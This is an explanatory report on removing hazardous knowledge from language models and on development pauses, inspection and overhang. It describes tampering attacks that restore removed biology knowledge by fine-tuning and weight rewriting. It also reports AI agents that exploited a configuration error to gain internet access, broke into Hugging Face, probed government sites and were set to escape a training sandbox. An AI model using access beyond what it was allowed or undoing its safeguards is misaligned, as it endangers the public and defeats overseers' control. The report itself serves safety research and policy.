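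Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic or generally harmful text out of pretraining data, their models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this may be because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text.

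A filtered model can still learn to refuse questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford taught their models to decline medical questions but answer others. The models trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. The models trained with document filtering did badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

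Developers cannot apply a filter to a model that already exists, so someone who finds a gap in the filter after training has to retrain the model from scratch or use unlearning instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, identifies computation as the main limitation of filtering, even though sorting the data takes little of it. Filtering also gives every user the same model. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because a company that wanted one version for vetted biosecurity laboratories and another for the public would have to train two models.

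Outsiders know little about the filters that companies use. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote in gpt-oss's model card that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The model that Wallace and colleagues retrained had therefore already been trained on data that had undergone some filtering. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter contributed.

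### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines that knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) call their version selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In their main test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology.

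Before training, they reserved a small part of every layer. Text labelled as biology could change only the weights in that part. For some of the other text, they switched the reserved part off during training so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining text. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

SGTM tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and trying to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1%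 of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

SGTM did not make relearning slower than strict filtering did. The Wikipedia model trained with SGTM relearned biology after 350 fine-tuning steps, the same number as a model trained on data with biology and related subjects filtered out. Relearning took 325 steps when only the articles labelled as biology were removed, and 50 steps after RMU. SGTM also needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same performance on general subjects.

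A developer that keeps a copy of the reserved weights can put them back without any training, which is useful if it wants to offer the full model to trusted customers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. A single training run produced a model that could switch between five sets of capabilities, and each setting closely matched a separately filtered model. Outsiders who receive the model without a module need roughly as much effort to recover the missing capability as they would with a filtered model, but the company that trained it needs almost none.

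### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make medicine harder for a model to learn than it would be if the model had never been trained on it. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and set aside the most medical of them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step in the opposite direction on these documents, which made its predictions of medical text worse. Some unlearning methods do the same to a finished model, but here ordinary training continued between the reversed steps and limited the damage to other abilities.

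The largest model had about a billion weights. After filtering alone, it needed training on 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. With suppression, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Losses on general text barely changed, but the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than after filtering alone.

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, too short to teach any model much medicine. The unfiltered model had learned mainly from educational web pages, so part of its loss on medical papers probably came from their unfamiliar style. A filtered model could match that loss partly by learning the style, so the number of tokens it needs to do so may understate how much text it needs to learn medicine. On medical questions, the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one until the end of retraining, but by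 then it did no worse than a model trained with token filtering.

Even the larger figure, 2.09 million tokens, takes very little computing. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token, it would cost about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used. Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts small in absolute terms. Their result shows that developers can make a subject take more training to recover than it ordinarily takes to learn, but whether suppression would do so for a dangerous capability in a large model remains untested.

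Teaching a model false information during pretraining has worked less well. *Deep Ignorance* added biology documents rewritten to include wrong facts and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Some of these documents raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with biology in general.

### Do larger models take longer to recover?

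The studies found that filtering leaves a wider gap between filtered and unfiltered models when the models are larger. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion weights, Maiwald and colleagues in models of up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues in models of up to 5 billion. The gap widens because unfiltered models get much better at the subject with size, while filtered models improve less. The studies' results conflict on whether a wider gap also takes longer to close.

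Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover a capability. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rose with model size on their main task, and they present this as a contradiction. Different experimental setups may explain part of the conflict. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the share could fall even if the number of tokens needed for recovery rose. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so the share could rise only if the number of tokens needed for recovery also rose.

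The dollar figures are also inconclusive. Recovery cost about $15 for the protein model with 650 million weights and $47 to $79 for the one with 3 billion. Each token costs about four times as much to process in the larger model, which could account for the whole difference. However, the number of tokens needed for recovery clearly rose with model size among smaller models in the same study.

Glarou and Jaggi report token counts directly, and they increase the amount of pretraining text in proportion to model size. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss.

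| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

After document filtering alone, larger models needed no more tokens than smaller ones, and perhaps slightly fewer. The number rose substantially with model size only after suppression, and even then it fell as a share of pretraining, from about 0.017% to 0.010%. Token filtering also worked less well here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Their figures imply that at 1.8 billion weights, token removal required nearly nine times as much fine-tuning text as document filtering, compared with about twice as much in the largest models here. The difference in model size may explain some of this gap, but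 the teams also used different filter settings.

Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of size could eventually reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter missed, or from a few examples in a user's request. The largest models in these studies have 6.9 billion weights, and leading open-weight models are far larger.

Maiwald and colleagues think recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The price per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights in use, so if a model 100 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* needed the same 300 million tokens, the $50 run would cost about $5,000. The model would need 200 times as many tokens for the price to reach the $1 million that Wallace and colleagues assumed a capable attacker could spend.

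## Can anyone guarantee that a removed capability will stay hard to regain?

Nobody can yet guarantee that a removed capability will stay hard to regain for a determined person who has the model's weights. An experiment can show that a capability is easy to regain, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is hard, because someone else may find a better method. A guarantee would require a mathematical proof, and recent proofs mostly rule out ways of getting such a guarantee.

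### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a team retrains a model and brings back a removed capability in 500 steps. This sets an upper bound: recovery takes at most 500 steps, whatever anyone discovers later. If another team tries for 10,000 steps and fails, it has learned only that its own method does not work within 10,000 steps. To claim that a model is safe, a developer needs a lower bound, meaning a number of steps below which no method succeeds. Failed attempts can't establish one, however many there are.

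The choice of learning rate alone can make a weak safeguard look strong. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained a Llama model that had undergone unlearning with RMU. The model reached 60% on the WMDP biology questions in about 23 steps at the highest of five learning rates, but had not reached it after 510 steps at the lowest. A team that tried only the lowest rate could have truthfully reported that the model resisted 500 steps of retraining.

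Tests that only prompt a model can miss even more. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of one Llama model that had been made to unlearn hazardous biology. The version that best combined forgetting with general ability scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions. The best of five prompting methods raised its score only to 28%, but the best tampering method raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Testers can't close this gap by trying every prompt, since there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

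### Why the amount of information left is not enough

A proof that a removed capability will stay hard to regain would have to start from something developers can establish about a model before they release it. In the October 2026 paper that defines the loss hitting time, Rosati and colleagues prove that the amount of information left in the model cannot by itself give a useful lower bound on how long relearning takes. That information is a natural candidate because a model that holds nothing about a subject might be expected to relearn it slowly. Deeb and Roger's strict definition of unlearning uses this kind of criterion, requiring the weights to reveal nothing about the removed facts.

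They use mutual information, the same measure as Deeb and Roger. If someone tosses a coin out of sight and reports the result honestly, the report removes all doubt about the result, so the report and the toss share one bit of information. If the person ignores the coin and answers at random, the report and the toss share none.

A guarantee based on information would be a rule, B, that turns the amount of information in a released model into a promised number of updates:

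B(I) ≤ τ(θ; P)

Here I is the only information the rule uses, and τ is the hitting time, or recovery time, from the released weights θ under any training protocol P that the guarantee covers. The rule must give the same guaranteed recovery time for every model with the same I, so the guarantee can't exceed the shortest recovery time among those models.

Models with the same information can regain a removed capability at very different speeds, even if they give identical answers. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn will multiply it by 4 whether the weights are 2 and 2 or 4 and 1, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by questioning them. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, which here depends on the size of the other weight. If the input is 1, a small training step towards a higher output might change 2 and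 2 into 2.02 and 2.02, giving an output of about 4.08. The same step would change 4 and 1 into 4.01 and 1.04, giving about 4.17, so the output moves about twice as far.

A model whose output contains no information about the right answer can still regain a capability in a single update. Rosati and colleagues describe a task in which the input is +1 or −1 and the right answer is the same number. The model multiplies its input by one weight, a. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and every answer is then right. A rule based only on information therefore can't guarantee that recovery will take more than one update, even when the information is zero, and such a guarantee is of no use to a developer.

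The task is artificially easy because the input already contains the answer. A language model trained on filtered data has a milder form of the same advantage, because the English and general biology left in its training data make the missing subject easier to learn.

The team also showed the effect in small language models. It took a model that had been made to unlearn two categories of news story and changed its weights without changing the function it computed. Recovery took 280 steps before this change and 25 afterwards, although the comparison comes from a single pair of runs.

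### A worked example

A model with one weight shows that recovery time can differ even when the weights reveal the same amount about what the model learned. The weight θ starts at 0 and is also the model's output. The model trains on 20 examples, one at a time. Nineteen have the value 0. The target example, which stands for the dangerous material, has a value y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss on an example is ½(θ − value)² and the step size is 0.5, so each training step moves θ halfway towards the current example's value.

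Suppose y is +1. If the target example comes last, θ stays at 0 for 19 steps and then moves to 0.5. If it comes first, θ moves to 0.5 and each of the other 19 examples halves it, which leaves 0.5²⁰, or about 0.00000095. If y is −1, the final weights are −0.5 and about −0.00000095. In either order, the final weight always has the same sign as y, so it holds exactly one bit of information about y.

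Now someone fine-tunes the model on the target example with a step size of 0.1 until the loss falls to 0.01. Each update removes a tenth of the distance between θ and 1, which multiplies the loss by 0.9², or 0.81. The number of updates needed, rounded up, is:

τ = ln(starting loss ÷ 0.01) ÷ (−2 ln 0.9)

| Target example | Weight after training | Information about y | Starting loss | Updates to recover |
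|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of 20 | 0.00000095 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 19 |
| Last of 20 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.125 | 12 |
| Left out | 0 | None | 0.5 | 19 |

The same formula gives the figure for a model that never saw the target example. Leaving the example out makes recovery no slower than putting it first, even though leaving it out removes all the information about y and putting it first removes none.

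The difference between 19 and 12 comes entirely from the starting loss, which an ordinary test of the model's answers would detect. The example is therefore evidence against using information to measure how difficult recovery is, but it doesn't show that testers can't detect differences in recovery time. It also assumes exact arithmetic, since a computer that rounded the tiny weight to zero would destroy the information. Rosati and colleagues found a similar but uneven pattern in experiments with a language model of 160 million weights, which usually recovered the target material faster the later it came in training.

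### The reanalysis of Deep Ignorance

The same paper applies the argument to the models from *Deep Ignorance*, whose resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is among the strongest results for data filtering. Rosati and colleagues took one filtered and one unfiltered model and made a second version of each, with different weights but the same answers. They then briefly retrained all four versions in the same way on WMDP biology questions and tested them on 100 held-out questions.

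| Model | Weights | Accuracy on the retraining questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap on the retraining questions and cut the gap on new questions from about 15 points to 6. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it do worse on new questions than the filtered model as released. The rewriting needed no extra data or training, so someone trying to recover the capability could rewrite the model with almost no extra effort.

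Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply" an artifact of the particular weights, and that filtering may add little or no resistance. They claim much less in their abstract, and in their discussion they describe the result as a limit on guarantees, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering".

The evidence supports the weaker claim. Each figure in the table is an average of three runs, which differed only in the order of the retraining questions. All the runs used one training procedure and fewer than 300 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. We therefore can't tell from them whether the rewriting would still matter in a long run. *Deep Ignorance* also retrained its models on biology texts, whereas Rosati and colleagues used multiple-choice questions like those in the test. Some of the measured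 recovery may also be skill at guessing, since the filtered model scored 45.3% on new questions, which is about the score on the full set from always choosing the longest answer.

The comparison is also uneven, because the team rewrote the unfiltered model only to slow it down. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair test would compare the fastest versions of both models. If a different rewriting would also speed up the unfiltered model, some of filtering's advantage could return. Still, the slowed model shows that a developer could produce much the same apparent resistance without filtering anything, which is a good reason to distrust a comparison based on one version of each model.

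The *Deep Ignorance* team does not appear to have published a reply. A convincing reply would repeat the longer experiments on biology texts and search for the fastest version of every model.

### Could a developer release the slowest version?

If some weights learn more slowly than others that give the same answers, a developer could deliberately release the slower ones. In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues test a method of this kind, which stopped ordinary retraining from working while barely changing the models' general abilities. But they also prove that someone who knows enough about such methods can restore fast training, though they then have a larger model to train. The proof covers a broad class of methods that slow training.

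Such a method might still protect a customer who would otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident. To be useful against a determined opponent, a lower bound would have to limit how much progress any method covered by the proof could make over the whole course of retraining. A real opponent could still use methods that the proof doesn't cover.

### What a defensible claim would state

Even without a general guarantee, a developer can make a limited claim that others can check. The claim should specify who is trying to recover the capability, their budget and data, the cheapest recovery method known, and the margin allowed for undiscovered methods. It should also be dated, because the lowest known cost of recovery can fall over time but not rise.

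Several published studies already supply parts of this. Hossain and colleagues report the worst result for each model, and also an average over the malicious methods as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker might need. Glarou and Jaggi, who suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, retrained each model with whichever learning rate and schedule recovered the knowledge in the fewest tokens. Their result for the largest model could be set out as follows:

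| Part of the claim | The result for DETER, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who is trying | Someone who has the weights, can fine-tune, and tries several learning rates and schedules |
| What they can spend | Up to about 16 million tokens of retraining |
| What data they have | Medical papers from a public collection |
| Cheapest recovery found | 2.09 million tokens, to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model |
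| Margin | None stated |

Glarou and Jaggi limit their conclusion to the attacks and model sizes they tested. That is appropriate for a research result, but a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model would need more, above all a safety margin. The developer would also have to choose a unit for measuring how hard the capability is to regain. Casper and colleagues note that researchers variously count tokens, steps, compute or effort, and a safeguard that takes many steps to undo may still cost little money to undo.

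Che and colleagues borrow the idea of a safety margin from engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough to bear several times the expected load. Engineers can base the multiple on long experience with steel and concrete, but AI developers have little to base one on, and past errors have been large. In the RMU experiment, changing the learning rate reduced the recovery time from more than 510 steps to about 23, so even a twentyfold margin would have been too small.

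For a closed model, tampering tests can provide some safety margin because testers can do more to the model than most outsiders can. On 64 of the 65 models Che and colleagues tested, the better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting method. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompting attack, whose details most of the team did not know, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 models. If a closed model stays below a dangerous level even after its developer retrains it, people who can only prompt it will probably not get further. This is not guaranteed, because the institute's attack recovered more than retraining did on the other five models, and all 65 came from a single Llama model.

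Tampering tests provide no safety margin for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same tampering. To create one, the developer would have to give its testers more money, better data and more knowledge of the safeguard than it expects an attacker to have. Alternatively, it can argue, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that even a retrained model would not be dangerous enough to matter, in which case it doesn't need to establish the minimum effort required to remove refusals.

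## What capacity to resume does a development pause leave in place?

A development pause leaves in place almost everything a company needs to resume, and some of it can grow in the meantime. The company's models and data remain intact, so work can restart once whoever ordered the pause decides to end it.

| What remains | What can happen to it during a pause |
|---|---|
| Weights | Existing models stay, and customers can go on using them |
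| Chips | The stock stays, and grows if deliveries continue |
| Staff | Most stay through a short pause; some may leave during a long one |
| Algorithms | Known methods stay, and people can go on improving them |
| Data | Collections stay, and companies can add to them |
| Unfinished research | Planned training runs and half-tested ideas wait for the restart |

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, warns about this kind of growth. Even if a government let companies use their chips only to serve customers, the companies could produce training data for later use, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

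Staff are probably the most likely loss during a pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, progress helps a company attract talent and keep its researchers. A pause of several years would presumably make both harder.

### Eleven days at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incident happened on 20 September, and the pause lasted until 1 October. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with outside tools, but that ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running.

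OpenAI meant the stop to be temporary. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. This was its second pause in three months. The first followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company then stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued.

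Before work resumed on 1 October, OpenAI cut live internet access from all training of its most advanced models, which now browse a stored copy of the web (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company also had teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new environment. The models found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company expects future models to find more, and it can't yet isolate training completely because tests still need some outside links.

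OpenAI also used the pause to rethink its procedures. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On the same day it delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose behaviour "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). In November it announced a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

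These changes made training safer without making the next model much harder to build. OpenAI gave up only the training run in which the incident occurred, and said it would start a new run with more safeguards. It lost some time and computing, but still had the chips, staff and methods to train a replacement. It also decided for itself when its condition for resuming had been met. Its own judgment may be enough when a company is repairing its own systems, but a rival asked to stop at the same time would want proof.

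### Does delayed progress come back in a rush?

A common objection to pauses is that the delayed progress will happen all at once when the pause ends, because chips and ideas keep accumulating in the meantime. AI Impacts, a research group, calls this potential an overhang. It defines the term as how much more capable leading companies could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training.

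AI Impacts compares two simplified models. Suppose that without a pause, capability at time t would be f(t), and that developers stop for a period p. After they resume, capability C(t) is:

- **Catch-up:** C(t) = f(t), reached soon after the restart
- **Shifted curve:** C(t) = f(t − p)

If an AI system scores 50 on a test and would otherwise improve by 10 points a year, the catch-up model predicts a rapid jump from 50 to 70 after a two-year pause. The shifted curve predicts a score of 60 one year after the restart and 70 after two years. Neither predicts more progress than there would have been without the pause. Rapid catch-up is dangerous because companies and governments would have little time to study one level of capability before the next arrived.

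AI Impacts expects an outcome between the two, and gives several reasons why companies would not catch up fully. A very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth the size a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, talent and useful data, and speed up research, so a company that pauses loses some of the means of further progress.

The effect of the overhang also depends on how the pause ends. If the pause never ends and nobody can evade it, the overhang has no effect. The worst case is a limit that disappears suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government lifts it in a panic about a foreign rival. AI Impacts suggests planning for what follows a limit on training compute, for instance by raising the limit gradually.

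History offers little guidance. AI Impacts doubts that a close precedent exists, and researchers who looked for overhang in other technologies found it uncommon. Land speed records showed something like it, but the burst of progress did not last.

The naval treaties between the world wars look like a better match, though war complicates the comparison. From 1922 they restricted the building of battleships, while aircraft design kept improving. After the limits lapsed, the United States built warships at an extraordinary rate, including a great many aircraft carriers, but by then it was preparing for war and then fighting one. It would hardly have built so many carriers in peacetime, with or without a treaty. The available figures for fleet sizes are also too unreliable to show whether building caught up with its earlier trend.

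Better evidence could come from AI itself. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute matters most, and a company with a large stock of new chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, the company would also need the methods and experience that others would have gained during those years. Researchers could test this by training models with old methods and modern amounts of compute. They could also track a company's progress after a real pause, although eleven days is too short for this. If the company progresses faster than before until it rejoins the old trend, it is catching up. If it returns to the old pace at a lower level, the curve has shifted.

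Developers may be more likely to catch up after a pause now than when AI Impacts wrote. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. When models do much of the research, developers can use spare chips to make up some of the work missed during the pause, as well as for a larger training run.

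### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) uses an economic model to estimate the speed of a restart and the risk that someone restarts in secret. The model starts from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute doubles the speed of research, so research at a given level of capability gets twice as fast every year.

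In this model, developers partly catch up after a pause. If they stop for 12 months at the starting point while their chips keep accumulating, work that would have taken 18 months takes 11.2 months after the restart. They finish about five months later than they would have without the pause. Under full catch-up there would be no delay, and under a shifted curve the delay would be 12 months. If the stock of chips did not grow during the pause, the work would still take 18 months and the curve would shift by the full 12 months.

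Gan's main subject is an agreement between two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress per month = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the two countries. The second term, which Gan calls diffusion, represents what the follower learns from the leader. δ is set at 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At first, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it catches up, and it has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it starts only six months behind.

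Now suppose both countries pause development but keep adding chips. The gap between their best models stays the same, so an observer comparing those models would see no change. But after two years each country has 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. A follower that restarted secretly would then close the gap in 5.74 months.

The catch-up time is a breakout time, with the leader's frozen level as the threshold. Gan defines the response window, w, as what remains after subtracting the delay in responding, ℓ:

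w = catch-up time − ℓ

The delay covers only the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, so inspectors must discover the violation within the window. Heinonen's calculation for Iran differed because he also subtracted the time for detection. In Gan's main example the response is immediate, so the window equals the catch-up time.

### What each country would pay for inspection

Each country in the model chooses between pausing and secretly advancing. Each gets a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. These numbers combine the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the value of surviving and of controlling advanced AI, and the costs of development.

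Inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m times a month. A country that they catch in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Here e^(−mw) is the chance that the inspectors find nothing within the window. The condition holds if mw is at least 0.383, which means at least a 32% chance of catching the violation in time. A shorter window requires a higher detection rate m, which makes inspections cost more.

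Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5, which limits m to about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, adequate inspection costs more than a country gains by pausing instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Inspection rate needed, m | Value of pausing after inspection costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
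|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches the critical length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay for them. The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

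| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

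Verified safety research makes a pause less risky and so more valuable, which gives both countries more to spend on inspection and less reason to cheat. The model stops applying at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because from then on the scheduled restart comes before a secret programme could catch up.

A follower with equal compute, still six months behind but relying on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, so the two sides could still reach an agreement.

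In this model, each country's ability to restart development also deters the other from cheating, much as Schell thought disarmed states could deter one another by being able to rearm. A country that had given up its chips while its rival kept them could discover a violation and have no good way to respond.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18-month period, the follower's six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project, and the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence. So even if the reasoning is right, an agreement between the United States and China might last much longer or shorter than 18.9 months.

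Deterrence is also a low standard. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for leaves a 51% chance that a secret programme goes undetected until it is too late. A government that feared its rival might act irrationally, or that it had misjudged how much the rival wanted to win, would want better odds.

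The model assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen level is decisive in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first. If only the final milestone mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage.

Gan also replaced the assumed risks with those from the scenario the model is based on, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, so its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research makes racing less dangerous. Cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth less, and at the original monitoring cost cooperation ends almost immediately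 after it begins.

The more reliable finding is that the window shrinks over two years in every variation that gives the countries a window at the start. But this follows from one assumption, that the stock of compute keeps growing.

### Freezing or cutting the chips

If an agreement froze both countries' chip stocks, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months on any date, longer than the original 12 because the follower could not add chips while catching up. The window would no longer shrink, and with the main example's payoffs, the cost of inspection would never exceed the value of the pause.

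A freeze can't sufficiently lengthen a window that was too short from the start. It would raise the time the follower with equal compute needs from 4.4 months to about 5.1, still less than the critical 6.89. If both countries cut their compute to a quarter and held it there, research would run at half speed and the follower would need about ten months. An agreement between close rivals may therefore have to remove chips before a pause is worth inspecting.

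These results depend on inspectors knowing about nearly all the chips, since hidden ones could shorten the catch-up time again. They also assume that research stops completely. If people kept finding better algorithms during the pause, each chip would do more, and the catch-up time would shrink even if the number of chips stayed the same.

Cuts to computing have drawbacks that Gan's model leaves out. Some safety research and monitoring needs a great deal of computing, and companies earn their revenue from the same chips. Limiting what the follower can learn from the leader would slow catch-up without removing any chips. In the model, halving this diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, which is an argument for better protection of model weights and research secrets.

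### Pacing instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project would use a complete pause mainly as a stopgap. It proposes four ways for the US government to slow development, which it expects to become harder to carry out but better if done well:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies could use their chips only to serve outside customers.
2. **Minimum shares of compute.** For example, at least 70% would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research. Companies would have to publish most of that research, so that any hidden work on capabilities would benefit their competitors too.
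3. **Older models for research.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling such as 1% a month.

The second and third options are alternatives. None of the four removes chips, and the first two keep most of them in profitable use, which should make the rules easier for companies to accept. The project thinks domestic rules could gain at most a year or so if China did not follow. It puts the US lead at four to eight months but expects China to take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan's model also gives an estimate of about a year.

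The project prefers the risk limit because it would slow companies most when their models are most capable and dangerous. In Gan's simulations, however, such a limit increases the danger if a foreign rival keeps racing, because a slowdown near the end lets the rival catch up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. In the versions Gan tested, a monthly risk limit raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule requiring older models raised it to 87%, while fixed shares of compute lowered it to 41%. These percentages are no more reliable than the scenario behind them, but they show that the best domestic rule may depend on what other countries do.

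In the project's view, international agreements could gain years or even decades, but could also leave large amounts of compute that are not being used for capabilities research. It calls these chips "dry tinder" because they could fuel very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Its longer plan for an international agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which, as the name suggests, would put both sides' chips at risk. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause development from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

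### The case for stopping together

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing so that safety research and public institutions could keep up, but it did not propose an immediate stop. The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

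The idea has since gained support inside the industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to slow development. They said competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

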